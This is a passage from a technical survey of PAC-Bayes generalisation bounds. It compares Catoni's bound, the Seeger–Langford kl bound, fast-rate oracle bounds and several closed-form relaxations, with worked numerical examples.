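A longer list of λ values adds a larger penalty, but spacing the values geometrically keeps the list short. Alquier compares two grids for the slow-rate bound. A grid of all whole numbers from 1 to m adds log m, which is 9.2 for 10,000 examples. A grid of the powers of e in the same range adds only about log log m, or 2.2. Alquier traces this geometric grid to John Langford and Rich Caruana.

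Catoni's grid in Theorem 1.2.8 is geometric and has no upper end. The user picks a number α above 1 and considers λ = α^k for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The kth value gets a failure probability of δ/((k+1)(k+2)). These shares add up to δ, because 1/((k+1)(k+2)) is 1/(k+1) − 1/(k+2) and the sum telescopes. The grid can leave out values of λ below 1, since they give vacuous bounds whenever δ is at most 1/e. Writing C_k for α^k/m, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q and all k at once,

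R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−C_k·R̂(Q) − A − log((k+1)(k+2))/m)] / (1 − e^(−C_k)).

The user may now pick k after seeing the data. In the running example with α = 2, the best choice is k = 13, which gives λ = 8,192 and C = 0.82. The penalty is log(14 × 15) ≈ 5.3 and the bound is 0.0475. Someone who guessed the best C in advance would have got 0.0465.

A power of two happens to fall close to the best λ here. If the best λ were midway between two grid points, the bound would be about 0.049. A finer grid with α = 1.1 avoids that risk, but it has a penalty of 9.1 and gives a bound of 0.0480. The penalty grows only like 2·log log λ, so it stays small for any realistic sample. With α = 2, it is below 7 even when λ is a billion.

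Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues avoid the grid by using the kl bound to derive a version that holds for all C at once. Other authors give closed-form bounds that don't contain C.

### Fast rates for the excess risk

Learning theorists also use "fast rate" to mean that a method's excess risk shrinks like 1/m. The excess risk of Q is R(Q) − R(h*), where h* is the predictor with the smallest risk in the class. Alquier calls a bound on the excess risk an oracle bound. Such a bound involves the unknown risk of h*, so it gives no numerical guarantee for a trained predictor, but it shows how close a method comes to the best predictor in the class.

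The two senses differ when labels are noisy. Suppose a random process flips 10% of the labels, so that no classifier has a risk below 0.1. With an empirical risk of 0.1 and C = 1, the linear form of Catoni's bound stays above 0.158 for every m, even though the excess risk of a good method can shrink like 1/m.

For this, the usual requirement is the Bernstein condition. It holds with constant K if, for every predictor h,

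the average of (loss of h − loss of h*)² ≤ K·(R(h) − R(h*)).

For the zero–one loss, the left-hand side is the probability that exactly one of the two predictors errs. A predictor almost as good as h* must therefore make almost the same mistakes. The reasoning is the same as for rare errors, but it applies to the difference between two losses, which has a small variance when its mean is small.

If h* never errs, the condition holds with K = 1. It also holds for some noisy problems, including those that satisfy Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov's margin condition. In its simplest form, the margin condition requires the probability of either label, given the input, to stay at least τ away from ½. If h* is the best possible classifier, the expected loss of h is then at least 2τ higher than that of h* on every input where they disagree, which gives K = 1/(2τ). With 10% label noise, τ is 0.4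 and K is 1.25. K grows without limit as τ approaches zero, because two classifiers can then disagree on many inputs and still have nearly equal risks.

Alquier proves that under the Bernstein condition the Gibbs posterior with λ = m/max(2K, 1) satisfies

E_S[R(Q)] − R(h*) ≤ 2 × the smallest value, over all Q′, of R(Q′) − R(h*) + max(2K, 1)·KL(Q′‖P)/m.

If there are 1,024 equally weighted classifiers and 10,000 examples, K = 1.25, and Q′ puts all its weight on h*, then the average excess risk is at most 0.0035. Without the condition, the corresponding slow-rate result gives a bound of 0.0186.

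The proof resembles Catoni's but works with the difference between the two losses. The variance is at most K times the excess risk, so the proof can move it to the left-hand side, and λ/m again stays fixed as m grows. The factor 2 corresponds to the inflation constant, but here it multiplies the excess risk of Q′, which is zero when Q′ puts all its weight on h*.

Weaker versions of the condition raise the excess risk on the right-hand side to the power 1/κ, with κ ≥ 1. In this setting, Catoni proved rates of m^(−κ/(2κ−1)) for classification, which equal 1/m at κ = 1 and approach 1/√m as κ grows. Theorem 1.2.6 holds without any such condition, but it doesn't compare Q with h*.

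### Localised priors

The KL makes up 97 of the 100 units in the running example, so a better prior could help more than a better C. The prior that minimises the average KL is the posterior averaged over all possible samples. With this prior, the average KL is the mutual information between the sample and the chosen predictor. But this prior depends on the unknown distribution, and a user who spreads the prior evenly instead gets a higher average KL, unless the two priors are the same.

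Catoni approximates the ideal prior with a localised prior proportional to P(h)·exp(−β·R(h)), which gives more weight to predictors with low true risk. The theorems apply to this prior because it doesn't depend on the sample, but the user cannot compute it. Catoni therefore replaces the KL from this prior with the KL from a computable version that uses R̂ in place of R. On average over samples, this replacement adds at most β times the gap R(Q) − R̂(Q) to the right-hand side of the bound. Moving that term to the left-hand side increases the multiplier of the empirical risk.

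The result is simplest when Q is itself the Gibbs posterior with λ = β, because the KL then disappears completely. For β below m/2,

the average of R(Q) ≤ [1/(1 − 2β/m)] × the average of R̂(Q),

where both averages are over samples. With β = 1,000, 10,000 examples and an average empirical risk of 0.02, the average risk is at most 0.025. The ordinary high-probability bound with C = 0.1 gives 0.126 for a KL of 97. The localised multiplier is 1.25 here, against an ordinary inflation constant of 1.05, and it grows without limit as β approaches m/2.

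Catoni also proves high-probability versions, which have more parameters and less favourable constants. The monograph advises practitioners to try the simplest bounds first, because the elaborate ones are usually better only for large samples. Alquier knows of no application of localisation to neural networks. Its benefit is clearer in oracle bounds, where it improves the rate from d·log(m)/m to d/m for a suitable d-dimensional class that satisfies the Bernstein condition.

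### Gibbs posteriors with λ above m

For losses between 0 and 1, the KL of a Gibbs posterior from its prior is at most λ, because the posterior minimises λ·R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P) and Q = P already gives a value of at most λ. So A is at most (λ + log(1/δ))/m for any data. This bound helps when λ is much smaller than m but is useless when λ exceeds m.

Maurer (2025) points out in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* that most earlier bounds for the Gibbs posterior become vacuous in that range. Any bound that ignores the data must fail there, because when λ is large a flexible class can fit randomly permuted labels and still do no better than chance on new examples. In experiments on easier data, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy found good generalisation even with λ above m.

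Maurer's new bound applies to a single predictor h drawn from the Gibbs posterior. For m of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw,

kl(R̂(h), R(h)) ≤ (Λ + log(2√m/δ))/m,

where Λ is the smallest value, over all numbers r, of

λ·r + log( 1 / P(predictors with empirical risk at most R̂(h) + r) ).

The guarantee for h thus improves with the total prior weight of predictors that do about as well as h on the sample, wherever they lie in the class. Maurer sees this as partial support for the belief that wide minima of the training loss generalise well. Setting r = 1 recovers the data-independent limit, Λ ≤ λ. If the predictors with the fewest training errors have positive prior weight w, setting r = 0 gives Λ ≤ log(1/w) for every λ.

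Maurer considers a problem on the scale of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 10,000 examples, λ = 100,000 and a test error of 0.01. A rough calculation suggests that predictors with a training error below 0.001 need a prior weight of only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. That is a modest requirement, but nobody could estimate such a small weight by drawing predictors from the prior, and Maurer concedes that the bound "seems incomputable".

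*Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) uses a formula from statistical mechanics for the log-density of the Gibbs posterior, and describes it as overlooked in work on generalisation. Catoni's monograph does contain it. Let Q_γ be the Gibbs posterior with parameter γ. Then

log(Q(h)/P(h)) = the integral, from γ = 0 to λ, of R̂(Q_γ) − R̂(h).

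The right-hand side contains only training errors, which a sampler can estimate at a series of temperatures. Suppose that R̂(Q_γ) is 0.5 up to γ = 20 and 10/γ after that, and that the drawn predictor makes no training errors. For λ = 100,000, the integral is about 95, compared with the data-independent limit of 100,000.

With 10,000 examples and C = 1, Catoni's bound for a single draw (Theorem 1.2.7) then gives 0.0155. Catoni's theorems hold for a Gibbs posterior with any λ, so C doesn't have to equal λ/m, which is 10 in this example. Setting C = λ/m only makes that posterior the one that minimises the bound. If the drawn predictor made training errors, the linear form of the bound would multiply its empirical risk by 1.58 with C = 1 and by 10 with C = 10.

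## The Seeger–Langford bound as Catoni's bound with the best parameter

Catoni's bound requires choosing C before seeing the data, and in the running example, using a grid of values adds about 5.3 to the KL of 97. The bound that John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved in 2001 has no C and, apart from a logarithmic term in m, equals the exponential form of Catoni's bound with the best C for the sample.

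### The kl bound

Fix a prior P and a δ before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(R̂(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√m/δ)) / m.

The constant 2√m comes from Maurer's 2004 note. The inequality bounds R(Q) only implicitly, so the user has to solve for R(Q). *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) defines two inverses for this purpose. The upper inverse is the largest p between 0 and 1 with kl(q,p) ≤ ε, and the lower inverse is the smallest such p. For fixed q, kl(q,p) is zero at p = q and grows as p moves away in either direction, so bisection finds both.

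In the running example the right-hand side is 105.3/10,000 = 0.01053. With an empirical risk of 0.02, halving the interval from 0.02 to 1 twenty times locates the upper inverse to within a millionth. Newton's method is faster. Starting from McAllester's 0.0926, it reaches the kl bound to four decimals in three steps, giving 0.0530, 0.0476 and 0.0474. The lower inverse is 0.0059. Both limits hold on the same event of probability 1 − δ, whereas Catoni's upper and lower limits require separate events. With an empirical risk of 0, the equation has the explicit solution 1 − e^(−0.01053) = 0.0105.

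Pinsker's inequality, kl(q,p) ≥ 2(p − q)², turns the kl bound into McAllester's bound. Other lower bounds on kl give simpler formulas with a fast or mixed rate.

### Where 2√m comes from

The proof has the same structure as Catoni's, with m·kl(R̂(h), R(h)) in place of U(h). The difference lies in the average over samples. Take the zero–one loss and a fixed predictor with risk p. It makes k mistakes with probability

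(m choose k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(m−k),

and exp(m·kl(k/m, p)) equals (k/m)^k·(1 − k/m)^(m−k) divided by p^k·(1 − p)^(m−k). The factors containing p cancel, so the average is

the sum, over k from 0 to m, of (m choose k)·(k/m)^k·(1 − k/m)^(m−k).

Each term is the probability that a coin with bias k/m lands heads exactly k times in m tosses. This probability is 1 for k = 0 and k = m, and about 0.8/√m when k is near m/2. There are m + 1 terms, so the sum is of order √m.

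Maurer shows that it is at most e^(1/(12m))·√(πm/2) + 2, which is 127 for 10,000 examples, and then uses the simpler upper bound 2√m, which is 200. Using 127 instead would lower the kl bound only from 0.0474 to 0.0473. According to *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023), Langford and Seeger had m where Maurer has 2√m, which makes the logarithm 9.2 instead of 5.3. The same paper extends the kl bound to hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, for users who keep collecting data.

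Maurer also proves that the average is at least √m for the zero–one loss, so a sharper calculation can reduce the logarithmic term to ½·log m at best, which is 4.6 here. The change of measure can't be tightened in the worst case either, because a posterior proportional to P(h)·exp(m·kl(R̂(h), R(h))) makes that step exact. Maurer concludes that removing the term, if possible, "would have to follow a completely different path".

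Some bounds of the time had a log log m term, or none, but multiplied the KL by a constant above 1. In the running example, this is a bad trade if the constant exceeds 1.055, because the constant then adds more than the 5.3 that the trade saves.

### A theorem with a free choice of comparison function

Pascal Germain and colleagues showed in 2009 that many PAC-Bayes bounds are special cases of one theorem, and Luc Bégin and colleagues restated it in 2016 under weaker conditions. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, build on this version. The user picks a convex function Δ(q,p) that compares an empirical risk q with a risk p. Like C, it must not depend on the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

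Δ(R̂(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log(I_Δ/δ)) / m.

Here I_Δ is the largest value, over all r between 0 and 1, of the average of exp(m·Δ(k/m, r)), where k is the number of mistakes that a predictor with risk r makes on m examples.

The proof uses Jensen's inequality, the change of measure and Markov's inequality, as Catoni's does. The average that remains depends on the unknown risk of each predictor, so the proof then replaces this average with its worst case over r. Maurer's lemma again covers losses strictly between 0 and 1.

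Three choices of Δ give bounds that have already appeared. Φ is Catoni's function, which depends on C. The last column uses an empirical risk of 0.02.

| Δ(q,p) | log I_Δ | Resulting bound | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C·(p − q) | at most mC²/8 | Slow-rate bound | 0.091 at C = 0.28 |
| C·(Φ(p) − q) | 0 | Catoni's, exponential form | 0.0468 at C = 1 |
| kl(q,p) | between log √m and log(2√m) | kl bound | 0.0474 |

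In the first row, mC²/8 is about 100 at C = 0.28, as much as the KL and log(1/δ) together. The second row has no such term because Catoni built Φ from the exact transform of a coin flip. Using a squared difference gives McAllester's bound. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that McAllester's proof needs ((2m − 1)/m)·(p − q)² instead of the usual 2(p − q)², which explains the 2m − 1 in the original version.

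### The link between the two bounds

Write Δ_C for Catoni's comparison function:

Δ_C(q,p) = C·(Φ(p) − q) = −log(1 − (1 − e^(−C))·p) − C·q.

When p is larger than q, the binary relative entropy kl(q,p) is the largest value of Δ_C(q,p) over all positive C. This follows from the change-of-measure identity in Catoni's Lemma 1.1.3, applied to a single coin flip instead of a set of predictors.

Let the "prior" be a coin that shows 1 with probability p and the "posterior" a coin that shows 1 with probability q. Let g be −C on the outcome 1 and 0 on the outcome 0. Reweighting the first coin by e^g gives a coin with bias

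p_C = p·e^(−C) / (1 − p + p·e^(−C)).

The identity then becomes

Δ_C(q,p) = kl(q,p) − kl(q, p_C).

The last term is never negative, so Δ_C is at most kl for every C. The two are equal when p_C = q, which happens at

C = log( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) ).

This is the difference between the log-odds of p and the log-odds of q. It is positive because p exceeds q, and it goes to infinity as q goes to 0, which agrees with the earlier result that the largest possible C is best when there are no training errors. For q = 0.02 and p = 0.0474, the formula gives C = 0.89.

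The same fact explains the logarithmic term. For each fixed C, the average of exp(m·Δ_C) over samples is 1 under the zero–one loss. The kl function takes the largest Δ_C for each sample, which raises the average to between √m and 2√m. The bound includes the term log(2√m) because C is chosen after seeing the data.

### A Catoni bound for all C at once

Theorem 6 of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues follows in one step. On the event where the kl bound holds, Δ_C(R̂(Q), R(Q)) is at most the right-hand side of the kl bound for every C, because Δ_C never exceeds kl. Solving for R(Q) as in Catoni's proof gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q and all C > 0 at once,

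R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−C·R̂(Q) − A − log(2√m)/m)] / (1 − e^(−C)).

The smallest value of the right-hand side over C is the kl bound. In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.0476 at C = 1 and 0.0474 at C = 0.89. The user may choose the best C on the training data because the bounds for all values of C hold on the same event. Catoni's grid gave almost the same value, 0.0475, and its penalty grows more slowly with m.

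Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove the theorem by applying Donsker and Varadhan's variational formula to two-point distributions, and they credit several earlier forms of the observation. Germain and colleagues gave it in 2009 as Proposition 2.1, Catoni proved it differently in 2015, and Foong and colleagues derive it by setting a derivative to zero. None of these works states it as a PAC-Bayes bound. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* comes close by remarking that Maurer's bound behaves like the linear bound at every value of that bound's parameter simultaneously, with an extra term of (1/m)·log √m.

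It follows from the new form that a Gibbs posterior minimises the kl bound, a result that Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) highlight in the abstract of *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*. This is hard to see from the kl bound, which isn't convex in Q and has no explicit formula for R(Q). In the new form, the best Q for any given C is the Gibbs posterior with λ = mC, as in Catoni's theorem, but now λ may depend on the data. A learner can alternate between computing the Gibbs posterior for the current C and updating C by the log-odds formula, and neither step can increase the bound. However, the right-hand side isn't convex in C, so finding the global minimum can be tedious.

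*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a bound of this type to certify language models that serve as judges. It minimises the bound over λ on the same sample used for fine-tuning, without held-out data or a union bound.

### A fixed C against the kl bound

The next table extends the running example to an empirical risk of 0.2. The column without the logarithm lists the value of p that solves kl(R̂(Q), p) = A. Nobody has proved that this smaller value is a valid bound when the empirical risk is positive.

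| Empirical risk | Catoni, C = 1 | kl bound | kl bound without the logarithm | McAllester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0157 | 0.0105 | 0.00995 | 0.073 |
| 0.02 | 0.0468 | 0.0474 | 0.0465 | 0.093 |
| 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.262 | 0.260 | 0.273 |

C = 1 is a good guess for an empirical risk of 0.02, where it beats the kl bound by a little over 1%. It does badly in the other two rows, and at an empirical risk of 0.2 it is worse than McAllester's bound.

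The identity with p_C shows how good a guess has to be. Let p now stand for the value of the kl bound, so that kl(q,p) = A + log(2√m)/m. Catoni's bound with a given C is smaller than p exactly when Δ_C(q,p) is larger than A, that is, when

kl(q, p_C) < log(2√m)/m.

The left side measures the loss from a poor C and the right side is the logarithmic term that a fixed C avoids. The condition holds for C between about 0.67 and 1.13 when the empirical risk is 0.02, and for every C above 3.0 when there are no training errors, so no single C satisfies it in both cases. At C = 3, the bound for an empirical risk of 0.02 is 0.071.

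When C is small and there are some training errors, the condition says roughly that the relative error in C must be below

√( log(2√m) / (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√m/δ)) ).

This is 0.22 in the running example, and it would be 0.54 for a KL of 10 and 0.07 for a KL of 1,000. A fixed C is therefore most likely to beat the kl bound when the KL is small, which is also when the logarithmic term makes up a larger share of that bound. Someone who has trained similar models on earlier data may be able to predict the empirical risk and the KL closely enough to choose a good C. For everyone else the kl bound is safer, because it has no parameter to choose badly and is about 2% looser in this example than Catoni's bound with the best possible C.

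### How much another comparison function could gain

Foong and colleagues show in Theorem 4 that, for a fixed dataset and given values of R̂(Q), KL(Q‖P), m and δ, no convex Δ gives a smaller bound than the best member of Catoni's family. By the link above, that smallest value is the kl bound without its logarithmic term, which they call the conjectured kl bound.

Their proof uses convex conjugates, but the change of measure gives a shorter one. Let k be the number of mistakes among m examples. Take as the "prior" the distribution of k for a predictor with risk p, and as the "posterior" its distribution for risk q. The relative entropy between the two is m·kl(q,p), so for any convex Δ,

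log I_Δ ≥ the average of m·Δ(k/m, p) under risk q, minus m·kl(q,p).

The average of k/m under risk q is q, so Jensen's inequality puts the first term on the right at m·Δ(q,p) or more. Dividing by m gives

Δ(q,p) ≤ kl(q,p) + (log I_Δ)/m.

If kl(q,p) ≤ A, the conjectured kl bound cannot rule out the risk p. Then Δ(q,p) is at most A + (log I_Δ)/m, so the bound from Δ cannot rule out p either.

When the empirical risk is 0.02, every bound from the generic theorem is therefore at least 0.0465. Catoni's bound at C = 1 is within 0.0003 of that limit, and the kl bound is within 0.0009. Getting a substantially smaller bound requires more information about the sample, such as the variance of the losses, or a different kind of proof.

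Theorem 4 lets C depend on the dataset, which is not allowed in a valid bound. Corollary 3 covers the realistic case, in which the user fixes Δ before the random data are drawn. For any data distribution, prior and learning algorithm, the bound from Δ is on average at least as large as the conjectured kl bound. This follows from averaging Theorem 4 over samples.

In the random case, Catoni's family may no longer contain the best Δ. Foong and colleagues give an example in which the empirical risk is always ½ and the KL is 1 on half of the samples and 100 on the other half. With 30 examples and δ = 0.1, the best C is about 0.96 when the KL is small and 8.2 when it is large. The best fixed C is 2.80, which gives an average bound of 0.943. The kl bound adapts to each sample and averages 0.887 (the paper prints 0.836, which must be an error because it is below the conjectured kl bound of 0.861).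 If the KL and the empirical risk vary little from sample to sample, fixing C loosens the bound much less.

### Can the logarithmic term go?

For a single predictor chosen before the data, the term is unnecessary. With probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(R̂(h), R(h)) ≤ log(1/δ)/m,

as long as the inequality serves only to limit R(h) from above. This is the Chernoff bound for a test set, and it equals Catoni's single-predictor bound with the best C. The kl bound with Q = P covers the same case but keeps the extra log(2√m). With 200 mistakes on 10,000 examples, the Chernoff bound gives 0.0236 and the kl bound 0.0262. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 0.0225, which no choice of Δ can match.

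The single-predictor proof doesn't carry over to all posteriors. It shows that m·kl exceeds x with probability at most e^(−x), but the change of measure requires a bound on the average of e^(m·kl). If a variable X exceeded every x ≥ 0 with probability exactly e^(−x), the average of e^X would be infinite. For a finite sample, the average of e^(m·kl) is finite but grows like √m.

Langford asked in his 2002 thesis whether PAC-Bayes bounds can hold without the extra term. Foong and colleagues ask more specifically whether, for an arbitrary distribution over datasets, there is a Δ whose bound has the same average as the conjectured kl bound. If so, the conjectured bound is valid, because the bound from Δ is never smaller, and equal averages then imply that the two agree on almost every sample. If not, the conjectured bound might still be true, but proving it would require a method other than the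 generic theorem.

The numerical evidence is mixed. Foong and colleagues trained a small neural network to represent Δ, and in some random settings its average bound came close to the conjectured value. In harder settings the optimisation became unstable. They list several technical explanations, but also say the answer to their question may be no.

Hellström and Guedj (2023), in *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*, show that the term disappears from guarantees that only hold on average over samples. If R̂, R and KL denote averages over both Q and the sample, then

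kl(R̂, R) ≤ KL/m.

These averages are fixed numbers, so the best C isn't random and choosing it adds no term to the bound. With an average empirical risk of 0.02 and an average KL of 97, the average risk is at most 0.0460.

They also generalise Foong and colleagues' conclusion to unbounded losses. The best comparison function is the convex conjugate of the logarithm of the loss's Laplace transform, or of a known upper bound on that logarithm. For Bernoulli losses this is kl(q,p), and for Gaussian losses with variance σ² it is (p − q)²/(2σ²).

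For guarantees that hold with high probability, Hellström and Guedj replace 2√m by

(π²/3)·(1 + the smaller of m·R̂(Q) and KL(Q‖P))².

With no training errors, the logarithm of this is 1.2 instead of 5.3, and the bound in the running example falls from 0.0105 to 0.0101. Catoni's limit of 0.00995 is still smaller. With 200 training errors and a KL of 97, the logarithm is 10.4, so the replacement makes the bound worse. At 10,000 examples, the replacement helps only if the average number of training errors or the KL is below about 6.8. Hellström and Guedj say it is an open question whether the term can be reduced to a constant.

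Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, write that their bounds eliminate the "extraneous" term. DPI stands for data processing inequality, the fact that passing two distributions through the same channel cannot make them easier to tell apart. Their result concerns individual predictors from a finite class. With a uniform prior over M predictors, the limiting form of their bound gives, for all h at once,

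kl(R̂(h), R(h)) ≤ (log M + log(1/δ)) / m.

This is the older Occam bound, which also follows from the Chernoff bound and a union bound over the M predictors. It is tighter than the kl bound when the posterior puts all its weight on one predictor. Guan and colleagues compare the two in that setting, with 50 classifiers and between 100 and 1,600 examples. When the posterior is spread evenly over the better half of the class, the KL is only log 2, but the new bound does not shrink to match.

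Their result is also weaker than the Occam bound when the prior is uneven, because it depends on the smallest prior probability in the class instead of the prior probability of h. Suppose one of 1,024 predictors has prior probability ½ and the others share the rest equally. For the predictor with probability ½, the term that depends on the prior is log 2 ≈ 0.7 in the Occam bound, while in the bound of Guan and colleagues it is log 2,046 ≈ 7.6 for every predictor. Neither result removes the logarithmic term for general posteriors, so both leave Foong and colleagues' question open.

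## Simpler formulas with a fast or mixed rate

Bisection solves the kl bound quickly, so someone who only wants a numerical bound for a trained predictor has no reason to use a looser one. But the kl bound doesn't show how the limit on the risk depends on the training error and the KL. It is also awkward as a training objective, because it has no explicit formula to differentiate and isn't convex in Q. Several authors therefore replace kl with a smaller function that they can solve for R(Q), which loosens the bound.

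The final guarantee need not use the looser bound from training. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) train networks on such formulas and then compute the kl bound for the resulting posterior. The formulas below follow from the kl bound by algebra alone, so they all hold on the same event of probability 1 − δ, and switching between them does not lower the confidence level.

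Write B for the right-hand side of the kl bound:

B = (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√m/δ)) / m.

This is the complexity term A plus log(2√m)/m. In the running example, B is 0.01053.

### The refined Pinsker inequality

For q below p, the refined Pinsker inequality states that

kl(q,p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p).

To derive it, hold q fixed. kl(q,p) is zero at p = q, and its derivative in p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), so

kl(q,p) = the integral, from t = q to t = p, of (t − q)/(t(1 − t)).

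A larger denominator gives a smaller integral. The denominator t(1 − t) is the variance of a coin flip and never exceeds ¼. Replacing it with ¼ gives 2(p − q)², the ordinary Pinsker inequality behind McAllester's bound. The denominator is also at most p throughout the interval, and replacing it with p gives the refined inequality, which is tighter when p is below ¼. For q = 0.02 and p = 0.0474, kl is 0.0105, the refined inequality gives 0.0079 and the ordinary one gives 0.0015.

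Applied to the kl bound, the refined inequality gives

R(Q) − R̂(Q) ≤ √(2·R(Q)·B).

The unknown risk R(Q) now appears on both sides. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020) point out in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* that two later bounds start from this inequality, which corresponds to choosing Δ(q,p) = (p − q)²/(2p) in the generic theorem. The two bounds differ in how they remove R(Q) from the right-hand side.

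### Thiemann's bound and alternating minimisation

Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, use the inequality √(xy) ≤ ½(Cx + y/C), which holds for every positive C. With x = R(Q) and y = 2B, the right-hand side above becomes (C/2)·R(Q) + B/C. Collecting the terms with R(Q) gives, for all Q and all C between 0 and 2 at once,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q)/(1 − C/2) + B/(C(1 − C/2)).

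The parameter λ in Thiemann and colleagues' bound plays the same role as Catoni's C. The linear form of Catoni's bound divides C·R̂(Q) + A by 1 − e^(−C). Thiemann's bound divides C·R̂(Q) + B by C − C²/2, which is smaller than 1 − e^(−C). Thiemann's bound is therefore looser than Catoni's linear form at any given C, but it lets the user choose C after seeing the data.

For fixed C, the bound is convex in Q, and the Gibbs posterior with λ = mC minimises it. For fixed Q, it is convex in C, and the best value is

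C = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 2R̂(Q)/B)).

The learner can therefore alternate between the two updates, as with the all-C version of Catoni's bound. In the running example with an empirical risk of 0.02, the best C is 0.63 and the bound is 0.0536. Without training errors, the best C is 1 and the bound is 2B.

The bound is not convex in Q and C jointly, so alternating minimisation could stop at a local minimum. To study this, Thiemann and colleagues substitute the Gibbs posterior, which leaves a function of C alone:

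[log(2√m/δ) − log Z] / (mC(1 − C/2)), where Z is the prior average of exp(−mC·R̂(h)).

They prove that this function has a single minimum if the training errors of predictors drawn from the Gibbs posterior don't vary too much. One sufficient condition is that R̂(Q) exceeds (1 − C)·m times the variance of R̂(h) under Q, for every relevant C. In their experiments, the function had a single minimum even when the sufficient conditions failed.

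Both updates require averages over the whole prior. Thiemann and colleagues make these averages easy to compute by using a finite set of weak classifiers, each trained on a small subsample and tested on the examples it didn't see. Neural networks usually need Gaussian posteriors and gradient descent instead, and restricting Q to Gaussians can destroy the convexity.

### Solving the quadratic instead

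The inequality R(Q) − R̂(Q) ≤ √(2·R(Q)·B) is quadratic in √R(Q). Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari (2019), in *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, solve it directly and obtain

R(Q) ≤ ( √(R̂(Q) + B/2) + √(B/2) )²

= R̂(Q) + B + √(2R̂(Q)·B + B²).

The second line shows the mixed rate. If the empirical risk is zero, the square root equals B and the bound is 2B, which is of order 1/m for a fixed KL, apart from the logarithm. Otherwise, the term 2R̂(Q)·B dominates under the root as m grows, and the rate is 1/√m.

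This is exactly Thiemann's bound with the best C. For any value of R(Q), the minimum of (C/2)·R(Q) + B/C over C is √(2·R(Q)·B), so introducing C and then optimising it does not loosen the bound. The choice between the two is a matter of convenience, since Thiemann's bound has exact alternating updates and this one has no parameter.

Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin had published a simpler closed form in 2013, in the paper that introduced their variance bound:

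R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √(2R̂(Q)·B) + 2B.

It follows from the bound of Rivasplata and colleagues by splitting the square root of a sum into two roots. In the running example it gives 0.0616.

All three bounds equal 2B when there are no training errors, which is about twice the kl bound. The factor of two comes from the refined Pinsker inequality. At q = 0, kl(q,p) is −log(1 − p), which is about p for small p, but the inequality gives a lower bound of only p/2.

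### Three formulas from Catoni's bound

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues avoid the factor of 2 by starting from their version of Catoni's bound that holds for all C at once. Write γ for 1/(1 − e^(−C)), so that C = log(γ/(γ − 1)) and γ can be any number above 1. The bound is then

R(Q) ≤ γ·(1 − e^(−x)), with x = C·R̂(Q) + B.

The curve 1 − e^(−x) is concave, so it lies below each of its tangent lines. The tangent at a point a is e^(−a)·x + 1 − e^(−a)·(1 + a). With c = e^(−a), this gives their Theorem 7: with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q, all γ > 1 and all c between 0 and 1 at once,

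R(Q) ≤ c·γ·log(γ/(γ − 1))·R̂(Q) + c·γ·B + γ·(1 − c(1 − log c)).

A tangent touches the curve where a = x, so the best c adds no slack, and the smallest value of the right-hand side is the kl bound. The theorem therefore expresses the kl bound as a weighted sum of the empirical risk and B, plus a small constant, with weights that depend on the data. In the running example with an empirical risk of 0.02, the best values are γ = 1.70 and c = 0.972. The three terms are 0.0294, 0.0174 and 0.0007, for a total of 0.0474.

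Setting c = 1 means taking the tangent at zero. The constant disappears, which leaves Corollary 8:

R(Q) ≤ γ·log(γ/(γ − 1))·R̂(Q) + γ·B.

This is the linear form of Catoni's bound with B in place of A, and γ may depend on the data. Corollary 8 amounts to replacing the denominator t(1 − t) with t in the integral for kl, while the refined Pinsker inequality replaces it with the larger p. Corollary 8 is therefore always at least as tight as the bounds of Thiemann and Rivasplata.

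Corollary 8 improves on the constants in Thiemann's bound. In Thiemann's bound, the multiplier of B is smallest at C = 1, where it and the multiplier of the empirical risk are both 2. Corollary 8 with γ = 2 has the same multiplier for B, but the multiplier of the empirical risk is only 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39. For an empirical risk of 0.02, these choices give bounds of 0.061 and 0.049, respectively. When there are no training errors, γ can approach 1, which lowers the multiplier of B from 2 toward 1.

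The best γ for Corollary 8 has no elementary formula, but Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give a good approximation. With u = B/R̂(Q), it is

γ ≈ 1 + 1/(√(2u) + 5u/6).

In the running example this is 1.68, while the exact optimum is 1.71. Both give a bound of 0.0481.

Theorem 9 removes the parameter altogether. For x ≥ 1, log x is at most ½(x − 1/x). Applying this to log(γ/(γ − 1)) turns Corollary 8 into

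R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + B + R̂(Q)/(2(γ − 1)) + (γ − 1)·B.

The last two terms are smallest when γ − 1 = √(R̂(Q)/(2B)), where their sum is √(2R̂(Q)·B). Hence

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + B + √(2R̂(Q)·B).

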